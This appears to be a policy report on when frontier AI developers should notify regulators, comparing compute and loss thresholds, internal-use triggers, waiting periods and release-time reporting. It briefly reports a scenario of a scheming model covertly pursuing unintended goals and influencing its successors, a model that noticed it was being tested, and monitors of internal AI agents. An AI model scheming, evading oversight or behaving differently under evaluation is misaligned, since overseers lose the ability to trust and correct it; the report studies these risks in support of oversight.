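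When a different company adapts the model, the law can count only the compute that this company adds, but it still has to set a threshold. Under SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have created a separate regulated model. The Commission's guidelines generally treat the company as the provider of a new model if it adds more than a third of the original compute. If the original model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a company that added 5 × 10^25 would have passed SB 1047's threshold but not the Commission's, which would be 10^26. SB 1047's fixed threshold seems better for a notice duty, because work on that scale costs tens of millions of dollars at Heim and Koessler's prices and can change a model a great deal, however large the original was.

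Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is harder to deal with. It lets a small model acquire some of the ability of a large one without repeating the large one's training. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP on two trillion tokens written by a model with a trillion parameters. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so writing the training data takes another 4 × 10^24. The possible totals are very different:

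| What the law counts | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the small model | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| Training it and generating its data | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Both of these and training the large model (3 × 10^26) | About 3.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

Recital 111 mentions synthetic data, which supports the middle row. That is a reasonable compromise, but it works only if the developer knows how large the model that generated the data is. A company that buys the outputs through a competitor's online service usually doesn't. Counting the compute used to train the large model would account for the most capability, but it would also cover a student who distils a tiny model for a class project. No count of operations handles this well, because the small model's ability comes partly from compute that someone else used.

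A law may not count the compute that a developer itself uses for heavier post-training. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that laws count only pretraining compute. At the time, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. Developers also fine-tuned models so often that measuring the compute each time seemed impractical.

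The figures behind this advice are out of date. The reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI put on hold in August 2026 included the biggest runs in its history. If a law left out such work, a developer could easily stay below the threshold by pretraining a smaller model and doing more training afterwards. The practical difficulty remains for minor updates, so a law could let developers ignore them until together they exceed a few per cent of the total.

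Reinforcement learning compute also needs its own definition. Much of it can go into the model's attempts at tasks, which a developer could describe as using the model instead of training it. A sensible definition would count these attempts, since the model couldn't have learned without them. The developer might also decide to extend this stage after seeing good results. Article 52 would still require notice, but it would come late, because the developer wouldn't have known until months after pretraining began that the model would pass the threshold.

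### Thresholds based on the largest run or on the company

Cumulative counting makes the compute figure more complete but doesn't correct for better algorithms. A relative threshold is meant to keep up with the field by covering, for example, every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning find that this would keep the number of covered models steady, with a median forecast of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028 and a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

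A relative threshold keeps the workload steady and avoids too many notices, but it can exempt models that are no safer than before. If one company trains a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold for everyone else rises to 2 × 10^26, which would exclude most of the 2026 Claude models. Developers also keep their compute secret, so a company couldn't tell whether it was covered unless an authority collected the figures and published the current threshold. The Anthropic disclosure suggests that missing important notices is now a bigger problem than receiving too many.

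Lawmakers could instead select companies by their revenue or their spending on AI. SB 53 partly does this, since its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Spending, which Anthropic's June framework also uses, seems the better measure for this purpose because a new company can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it has many customers.

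A company-based threshold accounts for work that the compute used in a single training run doesn't measure. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company that finds a method ten times as efficient may need only a tenth of the compute for its next model, but it will probably have spent heavily to find the method. The law would still cover the company because of its size, even though its training run was small.

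However, company size can't determine when a notice is due, because a company passes $1 billion in annual spending once and may train dozens of models afterwards. The law would still need an event to trigger each notice, such as a plan to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Requiring notice only when a company meets both thresholds would answer much of Sacks's objection, since a start-up that spent $7 million on a single run of that size would not have to give notice. It would also exempt a small company that made a dangerous model cheaply through distillation. Lawmakers would have to decide whether that is worse than receiving notices from hundreds of start-ups.

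### Pretraining loss

OpenAI has proposed a measure that directly reflects improvements in algorithms. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss (their prediction error on unseen text) and use it to inform shared safety standards. A lower loss is better. If a model gave the correct next token a 50% chance every time, its loss would be the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity, which is also better when lower. This model's perplexity would be 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

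Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own results as a first step. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A compute threshold would not register an improvement that came from better methods. A developer can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it is available earlier than the results of most capability tests.

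The proposal was for limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better, which is a much heavier consequence than having to file a notice. Kaplan welcomed the data but objected to loss as the basis for a limit. Because loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, it can rank models in the wrong order. Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests, as 机器之心 reports:

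| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The objection applies equally to using loss as a trigger for notice, because the developer would have had to notify an authority about GPT-4.5 but not o3.

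Kaplan also thinks that loss is too easy to manipulate. A developer could change how it ends pretraining, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format, and get a higher loss without making the final product worse. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so the developer would lose nothing. To get a low score on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse model or lie about its results. A developer has less reason to manipulate its loss to avoid giving notice than to avoid a ban, but even a small reason may be enough when manipulation has almost no downside.

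Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards small models with very intensive reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. In Anthropic's tests of four recent models, the measured rate of bad behaviour fell as the pretrained model became stronger, from a score of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. But the objection has little force against a notice requirement, because few developers would redesign their training to avoid sending a short form unless they expected the authority to respond with something worse.

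Loss is also hard to compare across companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the result depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and OpenAI reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but without a common test we can't tell which model predicts text better. To set a legal threshold based on loss, an authority would need its own test text, kept secret so that developers couldn't train on it.

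Loss would be more useful as an item in the notice than as the trigger. A developer could forecast it from smaller runs before training, then report the actual figure when pretraining ended. These figures would not need to be comparable between companies. If a developer's new model had a much lower loss than its last one for the same compute, officials would know that its methods had improved and that its compute figures now understated what its models could do.

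## The case for notice before a developer uses a model internally

An authority that receives a notice about compute knows that a large model is coming, but not when the developer's staff will start to rely on it. With the hypothetical model, they start on day 120, three months before any customer sees it.

A notice shortly before this date would also combine some advantages of early and late notice. By day 110 the developer has real test results, and it can still easily limit what the model may do inside the company, because nobody depends on the model yet. It is too late for the developer to choose a safer data centre, but it can still keep the model away from the security controls.

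### Work that models already do inside companies

AI research is the internal use that causes the most concern, because a model that helps build better models could make the research move faster than anyone can check the results. Companies openly want to use models this way. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* includes an automated AI researcher in the first of the company's three main goals.

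Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that the model does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were.

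A model's ratings of how much its own developer relies on it are not ideal evidence, so the 26% could be well off. The rise since February is harder to attribute to poor ratings, provided they followed the same standard throughout. Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's evaluators had a high level of access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers had that evidence and were still quite unsure how to interpret it.

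Models also act directly on company systems. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its AI agents made in August and found that a monitor had blocked about one action in 47,000, or over 20,000 in the month, though many may have been harmless. Another system reviews actions afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that an internal model may call on other models, change the code they depend on and start training runs. It concludes that no single checkpoint, such as a filter on the model's outputs, can catch the combined risk.

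*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer by Stix and colleagues, describes two ways internal use could end badly. In one, a company unknowingly gives research work to a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model could then gain access to more resources and influence its successors undetected. In the other, a company's internal models speed up its research so much that it becomes powerful enough to threaten democratic institutions before the public knows what it has. Both scenarios are speculative, and the second requires a much larger lead than any developer is known to have. The case for notice doesn't depend on either, because theft is a more ordinary danger. A company's best internal model may be worth more to a thief than anything the company sells, and the strictest protections, such as keeping the model on machines with no internet connection,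 slow down the staff who want to use it.

### Models that customers never see

A duty to give notice only at release would miss some models. When Anthropic published its capability data in December 2026, the charts included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. According to 机器之心, the November model had a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale. If Anthropic never releases these models, a duty to report at release will never apply to them. The charts don't show what the company uses them for, and the models may only be experiments.

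OpenAI has an unreleased model from November as well. Reuters reported in September that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. That decision was responsible toward customers, but cancelling a release doesn't by itself stop employees from using a model. An authority would especially want to know about internal use of a model that had failed alignment tests.

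Stix and colleagues expected companies to hold back more of their best models, because a company that can automate its own researchers may gain more from keeping a model than from selling it. A few unreleased models are weak evidence that this has begun, since both companies still sell very capable ones. They do show that for months a company can have a stronger model than any it sells.

### Quarterly summaries

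SB 53 requires developers to send California confidential quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act bill contain almost the same duty. These summaries are not advance notice, because they are due on fixed dates regardless of what the developer does in between.

Suppose the developer of the invented model files a summary on day 115 and staff start using the model on day 120. The next summary is due on day 206, after 86 days of use and four days before release. If models enter use at random points in the quarter, the average wait between first use and the next summary is about six and a half weeks. A model could easily go from first use to public announcement between two summaries, as Claude Mythos Preview may have done.

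Kwon and Casper note that neither state requires developers to provide the test data behind their summaries or provides an independent way to check the summaries.

SB 53 already requires a developer to review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally", which is about the right time for advance notice. But the developer doesn't have to send the result to anyone until the next summary. Lawmakers could require it to file the review before the use begins. They would first have to define "extensively", which neither California nor New York does. The definition could refer to the number of users, how long they use the model, or how far the company relies on the model's work.

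New York also requires large developers to file a statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. This gives the state a form of advance notice that the developer exists, but no information about which models it runs.

### The dispute over the EU AI Act

Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use depends on how several of its provisions interact. The rules for general-purpose models refer to "placing on the market", which suggests that a model must leave the company before they apply. The rules for AI systems (a model together with the tools and software around it) also apply when a company puts a system into service "for own use". Under a recital, a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think most internal models in real use would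 come under the Act this way, because a model needs tools and connections before it can do much work for a company.

A developer could reply that its internal model is still in research. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a product is put into service, and also systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper answer that the first exclusion ends when use begins, and that speeding up the development of a commercial product is not purely scientific research. Their reading seems better, but it relies on a recital, which helps to interpret a law but creates no duties of its own. The limits of both exclusions also remain untested. Their argument covers only use within the EU, while the leading American developers do much of their research elsewhere.

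The outcome also affects the compute notice under Article 52. If a model that never leaves the company falls outside the Act, its developer arguably does not have to notify the Commission, however much compute it used. Even if the Act covers the model, the Commission would learn less about it than about a public one. Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers write a general safety framework for all their covered models, but they owe a detailed report on a particular model only when they place it on the market.

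### Three gaps in four frameworks

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, the two state laws and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They found three gaps. Each framework's coverage of internal use is unclear or incomplete. Each relies on assessments at particular moments, although internal models change constantly. And regulators cannot independently find out which internal models exist or what they do.

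| Framework | Coverage of internal use | When a developer must look again | What the authority can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probable, through the recital | After a change that the developer judges material | General safety framework and serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Explicit, but "extensive" use has no definition | Every quarter, and when the developer's own criteria require it | Risk summaries, incidents within 15 days, reports from protected whistleblowers |
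| New York's RAISE Act | The same, with a required link to New York | The same | Risk summaries, incidents within 72 hours, a register of developers |
| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Developers must cooperate, but the ban on non-compliant deployment applies only outside the company | Before external deployment | Code, training data and model weights, on request |

The Senate bill best illustrates the information problem. It would give officials the deepest access, including to a model's weights, but they could demand the weights only from a developer they already knew to be covered. A company could run a powerful model internally for years without giving them a reason to ask. Advance notice would give them that reason and make the existing power to request documents much more useful. This is probably the strongest legal argument for requiring notice, since doing so requires no new power to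 inspect or forbid anything.

### A waiting period before the next model

Amodei's November plan would require both a risk assessment and a delay when internal use begins. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later models. An agency could extend the delay substantially. The delay is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the proposal and broadly supports it, but would make the delay longer.

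If the hypothetical model finishes training on day 120, its developer could use it immediately for accounting or customer support. Capability researchers would have to wait until day 180, or until day 210, when the public would also get the model. An agency couldn't enforce or extend this waiting period without knowing when it began, so a law would almost have to make developers report the end of training.

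Anthropic has begun a shorter version as an experiment, in which it waits 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. Even on the optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude separate a takeoff in self-improvement from dangerous capability levels, the waits would total only 84 days.

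Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modelled how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays aren't longer because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The two analyses agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because both use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland writes for.

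These results imply that a developer loses little by waiting while officials examine a new model. That helps the case for a notice duty, though the results disappoint people who hope to slow AI down by years. Sixty days is long enough for an outside team to run a serious set of tests, while fourteen might be enough to read the developer's own results and ask questions about them.

### Proposals for disclosure

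Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would rely mainly on regular reporting. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) counts internal use as deployment. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated AI research and how well people oversee it, and would report material changes within four business days. That is much faster than 86 days, but the authority would still learn of a change only after it had happened.

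The blueprint also gives officials an emergency power to halt internal use. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This power is of limited use if officials first learn of a dangerous model from a quarterly report. But each developer's safety framework would also have to state when the developer will notify federal authorities, and a regulator that sets minimum standards for these frameworks could perhaps require notice before internal use begins.

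In October ARI proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). IFP, a think tank, recommends that Congress require transparency about how developers manage the risks of automated AI research. These proposals would amount to advance notice only if developers had to make the disclosure before using a new model for that research. A September letter to Senate leaders from ARI (2026) and other organisations was more explicit about timing, calling for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

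Stix and colleagues came closest to describing such a notice in 2025. They recommended that companies write a system card, a document on a model's abilities, tests and safety measures, before internal deployment and share it with selected staff and government agencies. They addressed this to companies, not legislators, but they also looked for precedents in other dangerous industries. They found that the rules for biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides limit access and use inside the organisation that handles them, so there is precedent for a law that applies before anything reaches the market.

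### When internal use begins

The weakest part of the case is that internal use often has no clear first day. Kwon and Casper observe that a model can gradually go from being an experiment to being something the company relies on. The invented timeline put the start on day 120, but use might grow in stages around then. On day 95, evaluators test an early version in a closed environment. On day 105, ten researchers try it on their own projects and keep some of the code it writes. On day 120, the company opens it to 2,000 staff. On day 140, the company lets it change production systems, the live systems the business runs on.

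| Definition of first use | Date | Easy way around it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use outside a closed test | Day 105 | Call the trial an evaluation | Accidents during testing |
| First use in capability research | Day 105 or 120 | Describe the project as safety work | Risky use in other departments |
| First access to production systems | Day 140 | Have an employee enter the model's commands | Five weeks of help with research |
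| "Extensive" use | Probably day 120 | Keep each team's use small | The ten early researchers |
| A set amount of computing spent on running the model | Day 120 | Count the use as training | One agent with dangerous permissions |

The last definition is the easiest to measure, and Kwon and Casper suggest that such a limit would be harder to game. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP for each token. If the ten researchers each use 10 million tokens a day, they use 2 × 10^20 FLOP daily, or 3 × 10^21 by day 120. Once 2,000 people use the model at the same rate, the daily figure is 4 × 10^22, and the total passes a limit of 10^22 within about four hours. However, the law would have to exclude the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, so someone would again have to decide what counts as training and what counts as use.

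Capability research fits the main worry better. At a company like Anthropic, where Claude already collaborates on more than 90% of research and development, a new model will probably take part in such research within days of reaching the staff. But the term could include too much. Amodei points out that AI companies have for years used models to make their chips more efficient and to write code that filters data, which helps to build better models but hardly amounts to a machine designing its successor. Jackson also addresses how to separate routine development from the dangerous kind in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*.

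If legislators leave the definition to a regulator, it could remain unsettled for years. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2026) criticised a proposed federal framework for taking this approach to recursive self-improvement, which has no agreed method of evaluation. It pointed to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still had no settled definition of the "critical" incidents that companies must report.

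However, a vague definition does less harm in a notice duty than in a waiting period, which might force a developer to stop useful work on a data filter for two months. So a notice law can use a broad trigger, and the best one may be access. The developer would file notice before it gives the model to anyone outside the evaluation team, or lets it change company code, start training runs or reach security controls, whichever comes first. Granting access normally leaves a record that an inspector could check later. For the invented model, the notice would be due before day 105.

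This rule needs an exemption for genuine tests, limited to a closed environment and a named team. Otherwise, developers would have to file a notice for every early version they try. The rule could also discourage some harmless experiments, since a researcher shouldn't need a lawyer to try an unfinished model for an afternoon. Requiring one notice for each line of models, filed before the first such experiment, would avoid most of that problem.

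### Models that keep changing

A model can change a great deal after its first notice. Kwon and Casper give the example of a developer that assesses a system in January, then retrains it a little every day in February while giving it new tools. By March the system may be far more capable, though no single change seemed important enough to report. Teams may also make their own versions that develop differently. The EU's code of practice lists some useful warning signs, such as access to more tools or more computing power when the model runs, but the developer still judges whether such changes have seriously weakened its earlier safety case.

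Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" has the same weakness. Suppose a regulator takes it to mean a rise of five points on a capability index, and a developer makes four updates of three points each. If the regulator compares each update with the one before, the model gains 12 points without a new waiting period. The second update would trigger one if the regulator instead compared it with the version in the last notice. Lifland's estimates of the delay assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, so they would overstate the delay for a developer that could split its updates.

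New permissions are easier to identify than new abilities. It is usually clear whether a model can now start a training run without a person's approval, but people can disagree about whether it has become significantly better at research. A law could require an updated notice for each important new permission and for any large gain in test scores since the last notice.

### Breaches that outsiders cannot see

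A company that releases a model without giving notice reveals the breach to everyone, and a cloud provider may notice a very large training run. Internal use is much easier to hide, because a company can run the model on the same chips that serve its customers, and an outsider cannot tell internal use from customer use. Kwon and Casper suggest large fines linked to revenue, a ban on external release until the developer complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal models, but all of these penalties depend on somebody discovering the breach.

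Once a model is released, an authority could use access records to compare the date of the notice with the date an employee first logged in. A developer that expected this check would have a good reason to file on time. If a model is never released, the check doesn't happen, and enforcing the duty depends largely on employees willing to report a breach. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing serious risks, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

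## The case for notice before a model is released

A developer can't hide a release the way it can hide internal use of a model, so an authority can check whether the developer filed in time by comparing the date on the notice with the launch date.

Notice at this stage also gives the authority a finished model to examine. On day 180 of the invented timeline, it can ask for the model itself instead of a forecast, and the month before release on day 210 is long enough for useful tests. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, reports that the EU's code of practice recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release. On this timeline, they would need to start by about day 182.

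A release trigger also requires no notice for models used only in research. A developer that trains ten experimental models and sells one has to file only one notice. Nobody has to decide when an experiment became a tool, or which of several overlapping training runs began the model. Most of the notice's content will already exist, because large developers usually publish test results and safety measures when they launch a model.

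By day 180 the developer may have settled its launch plans and resist changing them, though the launch of GPT-5.6 suggests that plans can still change very late. OpenAI had intended to open the model to everyone. At the government's request, it began instead with a preview for around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and waited 12 days for approval of a broad launch. But OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's models off the market. It may have been flexible mainly because of that threat, and developers might respond differently to a query that carried no such threat.

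### Time for defenders to prepare

Large-scale misuse by outsiders begins when a model is released, and some of their targets can protect themselves if they learn of the release in time. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. A criminal could use such a model to break into computers, but a software company that gets it a month earlier can find and fix the vulnerabilities.

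The White House order of June 2026 relies on this idea. It provides for "trusted partners", organisations that get a model before the public does, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. It also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, and sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. These measures don't require a power to stop the release, but they do require a working model, so notice before training could only help the defenders reserve staff.

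Notice before internal use would give defenders a longer warning. If the model in the example can find vulnerabilities on day 180, it could probably find many of them on day 105. Release is therefore the last useful date for warning defenders. The main reason to wait until then is that the authority would handle far fewer models.

### Reports due on release day

The American laws on frontier AI require developers to report on a new model by the time they release it, but no earlier. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, contain equivalent requirements. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set and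 notes that only Illinois requires an independent third party to audit companies' safety practices. Because that audit examines a company's practices, it needn't give anyone advance warning of a particular model.

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, copies the same timing. It would require developers to publish each new model's release date, intended uses and restrictions, along with the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outsiders took part. Developers could redact trade secrets and security details but would have to send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

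In Europe, developers that have signed the code of practice must give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each covered model by the time they place it on the market. The office can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if it has received an interim version and believes the developer is acting in good faith.

| Rule | What the developer provides | Latest date | Guaranteed lead time |
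|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Public report | Day of deployment | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Public report, and a full copy for the government if parts are blacked out | Day of deployment | None |
| EU code of practice | Confidential model report | Day the model enters the EU market, or 15 business days later with an interim report | None |
| June 2026 order | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | None, because developers may decline |
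| China's filing rules | Security assessment and filing | Before the service opens to the public | Until the regulator accepts the filing |

For the invented model, the American report would be due on day 210. The authority could read it on the company's website at the same time as the first customers. A developer may publish earlier but has little reason to, since competitors would then learn what is coming and when.

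Legislators could avoid this by separating the confidential notice from the public report. The FRONTIER Act bill already does so when a developer deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons. The developer may postpone the public report as long as the Under Secretary gets a copy by the day of deployment. Requiring every developer to send that copy at least 30 days before deployment would create an advance notice duty without exposing launch plans to competitors.

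The penalties would probably have to rise as well. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Its heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, and a company of that size takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. The bill counts each day of a violation separately, so a report a week late could cost $7 million, which is still cheap if that week lets the company launch before a competitor.

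Adding a lead time would also upset the political compromise behind existing state laws. CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those close to what companies were already doing became law. California and New York both considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea, so developers there need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Still, OpenAI has offered to accept more than these laws require. According to IST, its June 2026 blueprint for federal law proposed mandatory testing before release, without a power to block the launch.

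### The 30-day window in the June order

Under the June order, developers may give the government access to a model "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners. Thirty days is the maximum, so a single day would also fit, and the release to partners may come well before the public launch. Many accounts instead describe the order as asking for models 30 days before they reach the public.

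If the developer of the invented model gave trusted partners access on day 190, the government's window could open on day 160. The public would get the model 50 days after that.

The order's trigger is a capability test. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities. A compute threshold is much easier to apply, because developers can do the arithmetic themselves. Under the order they have to ask the government, though they can do so while the model is still under development. The benchmark measures danger more directly than compute does, but it measures only one kind. As the order is worded, a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone design a pathogen might not be covered.

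A White House official said the agencies had met their 1 August deadline for writing the detailed framework, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports. The White House didn't publish it. People briefed at a meeting with companies on 4 August told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly (*Scoop*, 2026). During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, restrict who could use it and log their access. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release.

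That last request fits the case for notice before release, since early versions can differ a lot from the final one. It also means a problem found in the review is likely to delay the launch.

Secrecy makes the scheme much less useful as a notice regime. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered. Companies that had missed the August meeting could hardly follow rules they hadn't seen. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology through voluntary rules that the public can't read (Fortune, 2026). There may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, because a published test would help developers train for it, but they don't justify keeping the filing date secret.

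### Voluntary reviews and one binding order

Press reports conflict on whether federal review before release has become compulsory. The official documents suggest that there was no general duty as of early December 2026. The June order disclaims any mandatory licence, so a framework written under it can hardly impose one, though outsiders cannot check the framework's wording. Roll Call (2026) reports that the administration considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea.

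Two other arrangements are also voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate their models before release. At the White House in late September, six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which concentrates on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcing it and that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

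On 12 June the government did issue one binding order, telling Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, and that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The government has not published it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and customers regained access the next day.

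This was a recall of two models already on sale, so it created no duty for the next developer. It may be part of the de facto licensing that Conner and the Center for American Progress describe. Even so, a developer that releases a model without first telling the government breaks no published federal rule, and it has no filing deadline because the terms of any such licence are unpublished.

The recall left customers without the models for almost three weeks while Anthropic added safeguards that officials could have requested before launch. Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI, but that didn't prevent the recall. An office with early access still has to reach a conclusion before launch and pass it to whoever can act on it.

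### China's filing regime

China has required filings at this stage since August 2023. Under its interim measures on generative AI, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, the company must complete the filing before the service opens to the public. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so research and internal use need no filing.

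The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024. Of these, 238 had filed that year, an average of about 20 a month. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. Products that merely connect to a model already on file can use a simpler registration with a local office, and 105 had done so by the end of 2024. This option is one answer to the complaint that filing rules would overburden small companies that adapt someone else's model.

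China's filing numbers show that a government can apply a release trigger to hundreds of services a year while companies continue to launch them. They are weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because the assessment deals largely with content, including political content that the authorities forbid. A company also has to wait until the regulator accepts its filing, so China's experience is better evidence about a licence required before release than about a duty only to notify.

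### What counts as a release

The FRONTIER Act bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access given primarily for developing or evaluating the model. SB 53 defines deployment in nearly the same way.

Selling access through a website or publishing the weights is a deployment, but giving the model to a firm that tests it for dangerous abilities isn't. Early customer access is harder to classify when it involves both use and testing. The 20 or so companies in the GPT-5.6 preview could presumably use the model for their own work, while OpenAI announced that it would continue testing during the preview. A developer could call this evaluation and publish nothing until the broad launch. That label seems wrong if the partners' staff are using the model to do their jobs, but the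 phrase "primary purpose" leaves room to argue.

Legislators could rely on facts that are harder to relabel, for example by treating access as evaluation only if the outside users work from a written test plan, report their results and don't use the model's output in their business. A hospital that scans its own network with a preview model would not meet the last condition, so the developer would have to give notice. The developer would only have to file, and an authority coordinating defences would want to know the hospital's name, so notice seems justified even though the scan makes the hospital safer.

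The bill also leaves a gap for affiliates because it doesn't define "third party". A developer that gives its model to a subsidiary with thousands of employees could reasonably say that it hasn't deployed the model.

### Staged rollouts

Developers often widen access in steps, so a rule has to specify which step ends the notice period. Suppose the FRONTIER Act bill applies and the invented developer does the following.

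| Day | Step | Does the bill require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Two testing firms get access | No, because the purpose is evaluation |
| 190 | Twenty companies get a preview | Yes, unless evaluation is still the primary purpose |
| 210 | Anyone can subscribe | Yes if the preview didn't count; otherwise only if this is a "substantial modification" |
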